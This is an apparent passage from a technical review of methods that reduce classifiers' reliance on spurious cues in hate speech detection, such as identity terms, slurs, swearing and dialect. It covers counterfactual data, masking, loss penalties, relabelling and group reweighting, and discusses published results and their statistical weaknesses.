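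Here *x* is a post with the pattern and *x′* is the same post without it. A classifier trained on that one dataset assigns the label a probability of *p*<sub>own</sub>, and *p*<sub>all</sub> is the average probability from classifiers trained on each of the nine datasets. If removing "Trump is" lowers *p*<sub>own</sub> by 0.40 and *p*<sub>all</sub> by 0.05, the pattern's relative spuriousness is 0.35. Most patterns scored below 0.2, so they had little effect on the classifiers' predictions.

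The measure can detect biases specific to one dataset but not those shared across the field, which may include style cues such as slurs. If all nine datasets overrepresent slurs in hateful posts, removing a slur will lower both probabilities by a similar amount, and the slur's relative spuriousness will be close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two interventions. Multi-task intervention trained a single BERT on all nine datasets at once, with a separate output for each. A variant that first had BERT guess masked words in hateful posts didn't help. Data-specific intervention added edited data from GPT-3, which wrote harmless sentences containing the identity words and paraphrased posts to avoid the suspicious patterns. Classifiers trained on the different datasets then decided by majority vote whether each new sentence was harmless.

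| Training method | Average macro-F1 on nine datasets | Macro-F1 on challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.3 | – |
| Multi-task | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Multi-task, correlated words deleted | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Multi-task, GPT-3 edits added | 86.4 | 88.5 |

Most of the improvement on the nine datasets came from training on them together, not from the counterfactual edits. The edits added 2.5 points, and deleting the correlated words had already added 1.4.

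The challenge set seems to favour the edits more strongly, but it has a serious flaw. GPT-3 wrote both the set's harmless half and the harmless sentences added to the training data, while the set's hateful half came from an existing dialogue dataset. A classifier could therefore do well by learning another spurious style cue, that text in GPT-3's style is harmless.

In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) built a balanced dataset instead of editing individual posts. They started from PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators had marked the phrases that name a target, make a threat or express contempt. A program combined these phrases so that every target appeared equally often with every hostile expression, and every hostile expression appeared equally often under each label. Two language models turned the combinations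 into about 364,000 posts, many of them deliberately implausible.

In a test on recognising threats, a model trained on real posts scored 73.8 on real posts and 56.6 on balanced ones (on a measure similar to F1). A model trained on a similar number of balanced posts scored 73.0 on real posts and 76.1 on balanced ones. It had learned to recognise threats against unusual targets while scoring almost as well on real posts. Balancing is also relevant to style, because a hostile phrase alone no longer predicts the label. However, when an expert checked 800 test posts that the same two models had written, about 24% had the wrong label.

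### Edits written by language models

Human edits are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. In 2023, Sen and colleagues compared human edits with those of ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, an older model built to write counterfactuals. They prompted ChatGPT and Flan-T5 to flip the label, and assumed that every edit from all three models flipped it.

Hate speech classifiers trained on human edits performed best on new datasets, and those trained on ChatGPT's edits were a close second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. Edits from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice helped much less, mainly because they often failed to change the label. For example, Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. Two of the researchers read 100 edits from each model for each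 task and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not flipped the label, compared with 14% and 42% for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's edits worked surprisingly well given how many had wrong labels, perhaps because the correctly labeled ones were varied enough to compensate. ChatGPT changed an average of 14.5 words or symbols per hate speech post, compared with 6.7 for human editors and under 3 for the other models. It also tended to delete identity words, which could produce the same false positives as human edits that remove the target.

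These models are old, and a current model would probably follow the instruction more reliably. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write edits that flip the label, and paired them with edits that keep it, made by blanking out words that hardly affect the label. It also added a term to the training loss that moves the model's internal representation of each sentence towards the version with blanks and away from the flipped version.

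| Training method | Original sexism posts | Human-edited posts | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no edits | 92.7% | 49.2% | 81.0% |
| Human edits | 91.8% | 91.8% | 83.1% |
| SALAD | 93.1% | 88.5% | 83.4% |

SALAD's accuracy was close to that of training on human edits, though the new loss may explain some of this. Both methods greatly improved accuracy on edited posts but gained only about two points on the new dataset. Accuracy on the kind of edits used in training is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other posts.

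*Labels or Input?* (Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee, 2025) used language models to edit memes, replacing hateful captions with neutral ones and regenerating the image with a similar background. This produced 2,479 harmless memes. Adding them to the training data raised the best model's F1 from 69.6 to 71.3, a gain smaller than the reported margin of error on either score. Accuracy changed by about a point or less for most models.

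### Swapping groups in Dutch posts

Bauer and colleagues used edits that are supposed to keep the label. They took 2,649 Dutch posts that mentioned a social group and replaced the group in four ways. In the first two, a language model chose the new group freely or picked it from a list of 85 terms. The third method tried every term and kept a swap if GPT-2 assigned the new sentence at least as high a probability as the original. The fourth used a dictionary to replace each term only with one of the same type, such as one nationality noun with another.

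The language models wrote better Dutch than the likelihood method, which often broke grammatical rules and produced oddities such as "coming out as young". The language models made different mistakes, and one model misclassified the colours of a football club as a social group and replaced them with levels of education.

To measure fairness, Bauer and colleagues put all 85 terms into 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates, such as "destroy [group]" and "hug [group]", and recorded how much the classifier's decision varied with the group, with zero meaning it never varied.

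| Training data | Toxic templates | Harmless templates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| Likelihood | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Dictionary | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that language-model edits did not make the classifier fairer, particularly on toxic sentences. But in their figures, every method improved the average and nearly eliminated the differences on harmless templates, though it also worsened results on toxic templates. The likelihood method did best overall despite the bad grammar of its edits, so natural-sounding edits aren't necessarily the most useful.

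A classifier can also score well on this measure by being consistently wrong. One that labeled every sentence as not hateful would get a perfect score of zero on both kinds of template.

The lower overall F1 for the language-model edits, 0.61 against 0.79 for the other two methods, is probably an artefact of averaging. All five classifiers, including the one trained without swaps, score between 0.61 and 0.63 on a plain average of the F1 scores that Bauer and colleagues report for the four labels.

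### Few studies edit style

Nearly all these experiments change which group a post mentions or turn an attack into something harmless, so they provide little evidence about whether CAD makes a classifier less reliant on slurs and swearing. For instance, Sen and colleagues' 2022 results show the effect on harmless posts with identity terms but don't report harmless posts with rough wording separately. The edits to words that express feeling may even have taught BERT to rely more on hostile vocabulary.

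A few projects come closer. Some of the patterns Zhang and colleagues found are stylistic, such as capital letters, and Calabrese and colleagues put hostile phrases into harmless posts. *PEACE 2.0* (2026), a tool for detecting and countering hate speech, rewords implicitly hateful messages while keeping their meaning, by swapping adjectives for synonyms, adding or adjusting adverbs, and translating messages into another language and back. But implicitly hateful messages contain few slurs, so rewording them adds variety to polite hate but doesn't provide crude and polite versions of the same attack for training. Other researchers change style inside the model instead of in the text.

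These training sets still lack the two most relevant edits, which are removing the swearing from a harmless post and rewording a crude attack politely. Sen and colleagues' checks of machine edits suggest that people would need to confirm the labels, as they would for test pairs, but this need not be prohibitively expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each edit and $0.15 for each check. At those rates, 5,000 rewrites with three checks each would cost $5,500.

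## Masking, discounting and relabelling known cues

Writing edited posts takes time, so many researchers start from a list of suspect words instead. They hide those words during training or train the classifier to rely on them less. Zhang and colleagues point out that drawing up such a list takes expert work, and that a list of single words can't capture larger patterns such as grammar.

### Deleting or masking the words

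To build their list, Ramponi and Tonelli ranked word fragments by how strongly they predicted hate on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront, and two annotators sorted the top 200. Slurs, swear words and words such as "kill" counted as authentic signs of hate, so they stayed in the training posts. The spurious group contained identity terms such as "muslim" and "women", and incidental words such as "people", "country" and "RT". These experiments therefore show how hiding a word works, but they don't test it on style cues.

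Removal deletes the spurious words from the training posts, while masking replaces each of them with the same special token. Both methods leave test posts unchanged. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that when a word is deleted, the classifier learns to associate the label with neighbouring words instead, whereas with masking it can associate the label with the mask token. Because the token never occurs in test posts, that association does no harm there.

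They trained BERT on each platform and tested it on all four. The table shows their average results over the twelve combinations in which the training and test platforms differ.

| Training posts | Macro-F1 | Harmless posts with identity terms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Identity terms removed | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Other spurious words removed | 63.9 | 25.6% |
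| Other spurious words masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking identity terms reduced false positives in all twelve combinations. On average, it halved them and lowered macro-F1 by two points. The false positive rate fell most, from 40% to 12%, when the classifier was trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, but macro-F1 also fell by more than four points. Masking the incidental words had little effect.

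F1 should fall somewhat, because attacks on a group usually name it. Masking slurs would probably lower F1 more. A classifier trained on "You are just a [mask] to me" could not learn from that post that the slur expresses contempt, and would have to rely on whatever BERT learned about the word before this training.

### Penalising a word's influence

A gentler method leaves the words in place and penalises the classifier for relying on them. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, listed 25 identity terms that carried high weights in a simple classifier trained on Gab posts. They then measured each word's importance to BERT as the average fall in the hate score when a program blanks the word out:

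$$\phi(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\big]$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the score before its conversion into a probability, and *x* ∖ *w* is the post without the word *w*. The average runs over many versions of the post in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. It therefore captures what the word contributes by itself, whatever stands next to it. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty:

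$$\mathcal{L}+\alpha\sum_{w\in x\cap S}\phi(w)^2$$

*S* is the list and α sets the strength of the penalty. If blanking out "Muslim" lowers the score by 2 on average, the penalty is 4α. The classifier can still react to "Muslim" combined with a call for deportation, because the penalty applies only to the word's separate contribution.

Kennedy and colleagues tested the result on Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the listed terms and that they assumed to be harmless.

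| Method | F1 on Gab | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Listed words removed | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% |

With the stronger penalty, the classifier flagged about as few articles as it did with removal, and its F1 was three points higher. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) reran the experiments in *Reproducibility Report*, with mixed results. On Gab, the weaker penalty again raised F1 (from 60.1 to 64.2) and lowered the share of flagged articles (from 29.5% to 25.4%), though scores varied by several points between runs. On Stormfront, the share of flagged articles rose slightly in the rerun, from 8.1% to 9.1%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had seen it fall from 7.7% to 4.6%.

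The penalty also moved "muslim" down 1,855 places in Kennedy and colleagues' ranking of words by importance, while "bastard" climbed 814 places to fifth and "traitor" rose to third. They welcome this because insults are a more general sign of hate than group names. But shifting weight from identity terms to insults may make the classifier rely more on style. Their test on news articles would not reveal this, because such articles contain few insults.

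An incomplete list can also hurt classification. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, applied Kennedy and colleagues' penalty to English tweets about women, first with the full list and then without "woman" and "women". F1 for misogynous tweets fell from 60.5 to 43.7, while BERT with no penalty scored 70.2.

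Their own method needs no list. BERT represents each word as a weighted mixture of the words in the post, and the weights are known as attention. If *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of attention that word *i* gives to word *j*, the entropy

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

is low when word *i* attends to only a few words and high when it spreads its attention evenly. Attanasio and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards high entropy for every word, which pushes BERT to take in more context. After ordinary training, many of the words with the lowest entropy were slurs, insults and obscenities, so the method should affect style cues most.

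Attanasio and colleagues' method raised F1 on the misogyny test only slightly, to 70.8, but on template sentences containing words for women, the chance that a random hateful sentence outscored a random harmless one rose from 71% to 80%. It correctly classified the tweet "I'm just a sk\*nk for understanding the basics of life!" as harmless, which BERT had flagged with and without Kennedy and colleagues' penalty. Attanasio and colleagues also report an average drop of 15% in false negatives, but they seem to mean false positives, because about 95% of the improvement was on harmless posts. The improvement on harmless posts is encouraging for style, but they give no separate error rate for harmless posts with slurs. On Italian templates, none of the BERT versions ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones more often than chance.

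In *Robust Hate Speech Detection via Mitigating Spurious Correlations*, Tiwari, Yuan and Zhang (2022) give a causal justification for penalising listed words. They draw a causal graph of the detection process and measure the spurious link between certain target words and the prediction by its causal strength, roughly how much removing the link from the graph would change the variables' joint distribution. They add this quantity to the training loss and show that the backdoor adjustment is a special case of their method. They test the classifier against adversarial attacks, in which someone changes words or characters to fool it, so good results do not necessarily mean that it recognises harmless uses of slurs.

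### Discounting what swear words already explain

Zhou and colleagues tested list-based training directly on swearing and slurs. They trained two classifiers side by side on the tweets that Founta and colleagues had collected. One, the bias-only model, saw nothing but how many listed words each tweet contained. The other, RoBERTa-large, saw the whole tweet. Training fitted their combined prediction to the labels:

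$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p+g(x)\log b\big)$$

Here *p* is RoBERTa's prediction, *b* is the bias-only prediction, and *g*(*x*) is a learned number that sets how much *b* counts for tweet *x*. An extra term in the loss keeps training from ignoring *b*. After training, Zhou and colleagues discarded the bias-only model and used RoBERTa alone.

Suppose a tweet contains a swear word, the bias-only model gives it a 0.9 probability of being toxic, RoBERTa gives it 0.5, and *g*(*x*) is 1. The combined probability is 0.9. If the label is "toxic", the loss is only 0.11, and training changes RoBERTa little. If the label is "harmless", the loss is 2.30. RoBERTa alone would have had a loss of 0.69 in either case. RoBERTa therefore learns about swearing mainly from tweets in which the swear word suggests the wrong label.

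Zhou and colleagues compared this with data filtering, which drops training tweets that look too easy and uses no list. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data and discards the tweets that most of them get right. DataMaps records RoBERTa's confidence in each tweet's label during training and separates the tweets into easy, hard and ambiguous ones (those on which its confidence fluctuates). Each filtered set kept a third of the data.

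The last three columns show how many harmless tweets containing each kind of word the classifier flagged.

| Training method | Accuracy | Identity terms | Slurs and group labels | Swear words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 85.7% | 64.7% |
| Swear words discounted | 89.7% | 14.0% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| All listed words discounted | 90.4% | 11.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% |
| Random third | 94.1% | 9.3% | 83.3% | 67.2% |
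| AFLite | 93.9% | 11.3% | 85.7% | 68.0% |
| Ambiguous third | 94.3% | 7.4% | 85.7% | 64.4% |
| Hardest third | 94.5% | 6.3% | 85.7% | 62.0% |
| Easiest third | 94.0% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 60.3% |

Discounting swear words cut those false positives by about a third, but it lowered accuracy enough to add about 590 errors on the 12,893 test tweets. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many harmless tweets contained swear words, but their F1 scores imply at most about 250, so the method removed at most about 50 of the false positives. Many of the new errors were toxic tweets that the classifier missed. When the researchers discounted all the listed words, F1 on tweets with swear words fell from 97.3 to 90.4, which implies that the classifier missed roughly one in seven of the toxic ones.

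Keeping the bias-only model at test time returned accuracy to about 94.2%, so the loss came from ignoring swear words and not from a failure of training. Some of the 590 "errors" may be better judgments than the labels, since the annotators worked from a definition of abuse that mentioned profanity. Discounting swear words also raised false positives on identity terms from 10.2% to 14.0%. As with Kennedy and colleagues' penalty, training a classifier to discount one cue can make it rely more on another.

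Filtering barely helped with swearing. The correlation between swear words and the toxic label was 0.58 in the hardest third of the tweets, compared with 0.67 in the full data, and training on that third reduced false positives by less than three points. The easiest third had a stronger correlation than the full data, but training on it produced fewer false positives on swearing than any other filter. The correlation in the training data is evidently a poor predictor of how the trained classifier will behave. Ramponi and Tonelli tried filtering across platforms, keeping the ambiguous third of each dataset. Averaged over the same twelve combinations as before, false positives on identity terms rose from 23.6% to 26.0%, and macro-F1 fell by a point.

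Zhou and colleagues also tested classifiers on 3,000 handwritten sentences from an earlier study. Of these, 300 were toxic but contained almost no swearing, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". Discounting improved F1 on the handwritten sentences and filtering did not, but every classifier did poorly. Reducing reliance on swear words doesn't by itself teach a classifier to recognise insults that contain no swearing.

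### Fourteen harmless tweets

The column for slurs is weak evidence that nothing works, since it rests on the same few harmless tweets as the 86% figure for ordinary training. Exactly 14 of the 553 test tweets with these words must have been harmless, because 85.7% is 12 of 14, 71.4% is 10 of 14, and 83.3%, an average over three training runs, is 35 of 42. Other totals, such as 7 or 28, don't fit both the averages and the F1 scores.

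A single tweet changes the rate by seven points, and the apparent success of discounting all listed words depends on two tweets, so these results can't show whether any of the methods reduces false positives on slurs. F1 is no more informative, because a program that flagged all 553 tweets would score 98.7, and RoBERTa scored 98.8 after ordinary training.

The same thing happened when Zhou and colleagues repeated the discounting on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had gathered. False positives on swear words appeared to rise from 63.6% to 72.7%, which would match a change from 7 to 8 tweets out of 11.

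A larger test set from the same source would not have solved this, because annotators had labelled 97% of the tweets with slurs as toxic. *SLAyiNG* offers a better starting point, with 790 examples of queer slang, half harmful and half harmless, although not every slang term is a slur. With 395 harmless examples, a false positive rate of 86% would have a margin of error of three or four percentage points.

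### Labels that training takes as truth

Zhou and colleagues found many apparent labelling errors in the test set. For example, annotators had labelled as toxic a tweet whose author complains of being so annoying as to "even piss myself off". Changing the training method cannot fix such errors, because every method described so far scores the classifier against the labels.

A classifier minimises the usual loss by giving each kind of post a score equal to the share of such posts that annotators labelled toxic. Suppose the classifier cannot distinguish between 100 harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), and annotators labelled 60 of them toxic. The best score for each tweet is 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags all 100. More data with the same errors would only make the estimate of 0.6 more precise.

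Random errors do much less damage. If annotators mislabel one post in ten regardless of its content, the best scores are 0.1 for harmless posts and 0.9 for toxic ones, and the threshold still separates them. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) gives a few examples in which most of the trained models predicted the right label where annotators had made mistakes. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) draws the same distinction for image models, which tolerate random noise but are sensitive to even modest errors that consistently affect one group.

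A penalty can make a classifier depart from its training labels, but only by adding an outside assumption, such as that swear words should matter less. It doesn't identify which tweets annotators mislabelled. Discounting does weaken the training signal to reproduce errors tied to listed words, because the bias-only model already accounts for them. Dialect is harder to isolate. When Zhou and colleagues gave the bias-only model each tweet's estimated dialect, false positives on tweets in African American English fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

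### Relabelling by translation

They therefore tried changing the labels, assuming that an AAE tweet and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four example pairs and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If a tweet was labelled "toxic" but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they relabelled the tweet "harmless". This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or about 12%. They then trained RoBERTa on the new labels in the ordinary way.

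The last two columns below cover the unlabelled tweets by users who had stated their race.

| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | African American users' tweets flagged | White users' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Dialect discounted | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling did better than every training method, though on AAE tweets it beat training on the hardest third of the data by only one point. Its advantage was clearer in the gap between African American and white users, which fell from 5.4 points to 3.7, compared with 4.3 for AFLite, the next best method. F1 on the test set fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels still contained the old errors, so a classifier that no longer reproduced them would lose points.

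Some of the new labels were also wrong. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average. If that rate holds throughout, about 150 of the 954 changes were mistakes. The classifiers used on the translations were also trained on the original labels or copies of them, so the method can correct errors on AAE but not errors that affect both dialects.

Translation also changed more than dialect. GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you f\*ck with this!!!!" into "Retweet if you like this!", which removed the swear word. So the relabelling may also have weakened the link between swearing and toxicity, but Zhou and colleagues don't report this classifier's false positives on swear words. If a translation softened a real insult in the same way, the tweet would get the wrong label.

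Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and strongly caution against using it in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on few varieties of AAE and language models sometimes add toxic content. They recommend pairs written by people, and annotators who speak or study AAE.

The first concern still applies to newer models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they tended to continue AAE text in standard English, most strongly after constructions such as "ain't nobody". *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for new translations by using existing pairs of tweets that express the same intent in each dialect. The models rated how well various traits fitted each tweet's author, and were then trained further with the score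 for the standard English version as the correct answer for both. This reduced the dialect bias, but any error in the standard English score carries over to the AAE version.

### Relabelling with language models

A language model can also label posts directly, without a translation. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applied this to four datasets with about 108,000 posts, too many for people to recheck. It identified the training posts that contributed most to a classifier's mistakes, had GPT-4o label them again, and replaced the old label wherever the new one differed.

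*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two specialists reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a classifier disagreed with the label, and attributed 335 of the disagreements to the label. Because they reviewed only disagreements, they could not find posts on which the classifier had copied the annotators' mistake. Those posts matter most for a style cue.

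A model can also make labelling errors mostly in one direction. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on 7,838 texts. They differed on 1,066 texts (13.6%). In 748 of these, the model labelled a text hateful that people had labelled harmless, and in 270 the reverse happened. If the human labels were right, automatic relabelling would have added false positives to the training data.

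The way the question is put makes a large difference to the labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. It labelled 30.2% of them hostile when asked for one overall judgment, but 21.8% when asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

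Classifiers trained on the two-question labels outperformed classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. Classifiers trained on labels from the single question did not have this advantage, and they flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. Neither of the two questions is about rough wording, so they may also help against style cues, but Hakimi and colleagues did not test that.

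### Choosing whose labels to learn

For reclaimed slurs, there may be no single correct label to restore. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from treating annotator disagreement as noise to treating it as information. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic dialects, distinguishes training on the majority label, on the share of annotators who chose each label, and on each annotator's labels separately. Jury learning, an example of the last kind, models every annotator and then bases its decision on a panel that the developer selects.

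Suppose eight of ten annotators are outsiders to a group and two are members. Each outsider has an 80% chance of calling a reclaimed slur toxic, and each member has a 20% chance. The majority label will usually be "toxic", and the average share of toxic votes is 68%. A classifier trained on shares instead of majority labels would be less certain but would still flag the post. A panel with equal numbers of outsiders and members would average 50%, and a panel of only members would average 20%. The data can't be used to determine which panel is right. Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations in this area are descriptive, meaning they report how a model treats different annotators' views but not how it should treat them.

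*ModelCitizens* treats the targeted group's labels as correct. Equal numbers of group members and outsiders rated 2,520 ToxiGen posts, along with versions set in a conversation, and disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, especially posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But they more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people, so members' labels are not always more lenient.

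A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on members' labels, beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5% on test posts that members had also labelled. Some of that gain may come from training on the same kind of posts as those in the test. ToxiGen's posts contain few slurs, so the result is stronger evidence about polite hate than about reclaimed words.

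## Finding the cues automatically and balancing the groups

Word lists miss any cue that nobody thought to list. Hiding or discounting a word also removes whatever it legitimately contributes. Another family of methods leaves the posts unchanged and adjusts how much each kind of post counts in training.

### Splitting posts by cue and label

Of the 1,000 posts in the invented training set used earlier, 400 contain a slur. Dividing the posts by label and by whether they contain the slur gives four groups. The losses below are for a classifier that can detect only the slur and assigns a score of 0.85 to posts that contain it and 0.10 to all others.

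| Group | Posts | Average loss | Balancing weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 340 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 200 |
| Hateful, without a slur | 60 | 2.30 | 3.33 | 200 |
| Harmless, with a slur | 60 | 1.90 | 5.00 | 300 |
| Harmless, without a slur | 540 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 300 |

Ordinary training tolerates the two high losses because few posts incur them. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

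$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of posts in group *g*. A classifier that detects only the slur can then do no better than score every post 0.5, which costs each group 0.69. Any other score for posts with slurs would push the loss above 0.69 for either the hateful or the harmless ones. On its own, then, the slur gets no weight, and the classifier has to find evidence that helps in all four groups.

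Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each post's loss by

$$w=\frac{1}{K\,P(s\mid y)}$$

where *P*(*s* | *y*) is the share of posts with label *y* that have cue value *s*, and *K* is the number of cue values (two here, slur or no slur). Slurs appear in 85% of the hateful posts, so each of those posts gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59. After weighting, hateful posts make up 40% of the total both with and without slurs, and the slur no longer predicts the label. The backdoor adjustment removes only the association that comes from the platform. This weighting removes all of it, including any part that exists because the slur itself makes posts hateful.

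Deep feature reweighting takes less compute. The developer trains a classifier in the ordinary way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that one on equal numbers of posts from each group. In the example, that would be 60 posts per group, or 240 in all. The method relies on earlier evidence that ordinary training produces good internal features for both genuine and spurious cues, so that only their weights need correcting. It can't add a feature, such as one for quotation, that the frozen layers never learned.

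### A test with the word "kill"

Most experiments with these methods define the groups by identity terms. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, used the word "kill" instead. They selected comments from CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, to strengthen the link between that word and toxicity. They then trained BERT in several ways and measured its accuracy.

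| Training method | Harmless comments with "kill" | Toxic comments with "kill" | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 96.7% | 79.4% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 28.3% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 44.9% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| Effect matching | 10.1% | 95.7% | 79.7% |

The published percentages fit a test set in which 46 harmless and 203 toxic comments contain "kill". Group DRO therefore correctly labeled about 18 more of the harmless comments and missed about 50 more of the toxic ones. This can happen because the method gives both groups equal importance, whatever their size. That would make sense on a forum where people mostly write "kill" in posts about video games, but in this sample it added more errors than it removed.

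Effect matching is Bansal and Sharma's own method. It estimates how much the word changes the label when the rest of the comment stays the same, then trains the classifier so that the word changes its prediction by about that much. The method kept overall accuracy high but corrected only about 2 of the 43 wrong flags.

### Training across environments

Invariant training doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It needs data from several environments, such as platforms, in which the cue's link with the label differs. The best-known version, invariant risk minimisation, looks for internal features on which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty to the loss:

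$$\sum_e R_e(f)+\lambda\sum_e\Big\|\nabla_w R_e(w\cdot f)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

*R<sub>e</sub>* is the average loss in environment *e*, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *w* is a multiplier on the classifier's output. The penalty is zero if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

In the invented training set, 85% of posts with the slur are hateful, but in the community that reclaims it only 20% are. No single score for the slur is accurate in both, so a classifier that relies on it incurs a penalty. But if the developers of every dataset had collected hateful posts by searching for slurs, the slur might predict hate equally well in all of them, and the penalty would not discourage the classifier from relying on it.

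Adragna and colleagues (2020) and Chuang and colleagues (2021) tried invariant training on toxicity. A later experiment on artificial data, in Sreekumar and Boddeti's *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025), suggests how much it can add to simpler methods. Networks were trained to predict an attribute that was hard to read from the data. In 90% of the training examples it matched a second, easier attribute, and in the other 10% the easier attribute was random. On test data where the easier attribute was always random, ordinary training was 62.8% accurate. Sampling the random examples more often raised accuracy to 73.6%, while invariant risk minimisation reached 78.6% and group DRO reached 80.4%.

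Sreekumar and Boddeti's own method reached 87.9%. It makes the network's features for the two attributes statistically independent on the random examples. They also tested it on CivilComments, with an artificial link between toxicity and mentions of women. When the link disappeared, their method lost less accuracy than resampling did, but they did not include invariant risk minimisation or group DRO in that test.

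### Using the classifier's own mistakes

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, use inverse propensity weighting without knowing the cue. They first train BERT with the usual loss plus a term that makes its final features less correlated with one another. Within each label, they treat the posts BERT classifies correctly as the majority group and the rest as the minority, and weight each group by the inverse of its size. They then retrain only the last layer. Another loss term favours features that seem both necessary and sufficient for the correct answer, which they test by setting each feature to zero in turn.

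One of their experiments used Yelp reviews rewritten to sound like Hemingway if the rating was low and like Shakespeare if it was high. Accuracy on the worst combination of style and rating rose from 85.0% with ordinary training to 88.7%, and overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 92.6%. Both gains come from a single training run. Literary style is also an easier case than slurs because it has no bearing on whether a reviewer liked the restaurant.

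On CivilComments, this method's worst-group accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training and about 70% for both group DRO and deep feature reweighting, which use group labels. But a classifier's apparent mistake can be a correct prediction on a mislabeled example. If annotators marked a harmless tweet in African American English as toxic and BERT classified it as harmless, the method would give extra weight to the wrong label.

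### Asking a language model for the cues

Weights based on errors don't reveal which cue caused them. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* trained a program to separate spurious words from genuine ones, but people first had to label example words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process, from proposing cues to retraining the classifier.

The method starts with 5,000 training comments, half of them toxic. GPT-4o reads the comments in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that the task should not depend on. For each pattern, it writes a short description and a line of Python code that returns true or false for any comment. One rule might check whether a comment contains "idiot" or "stupid". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that does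 not. Removing duplicates and broken rules leaves 223 of the 1,695 candidates.

Statistical tests then show which rules predict a label. For each rule, the program computes an odds ratio, which is the odds that a comment is toxic when the rule matches divided by the odds when it does not. The ratio must be at least 1.5 and statistically significant both in one part of the sample and in another part held back for checking. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten rules that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage.

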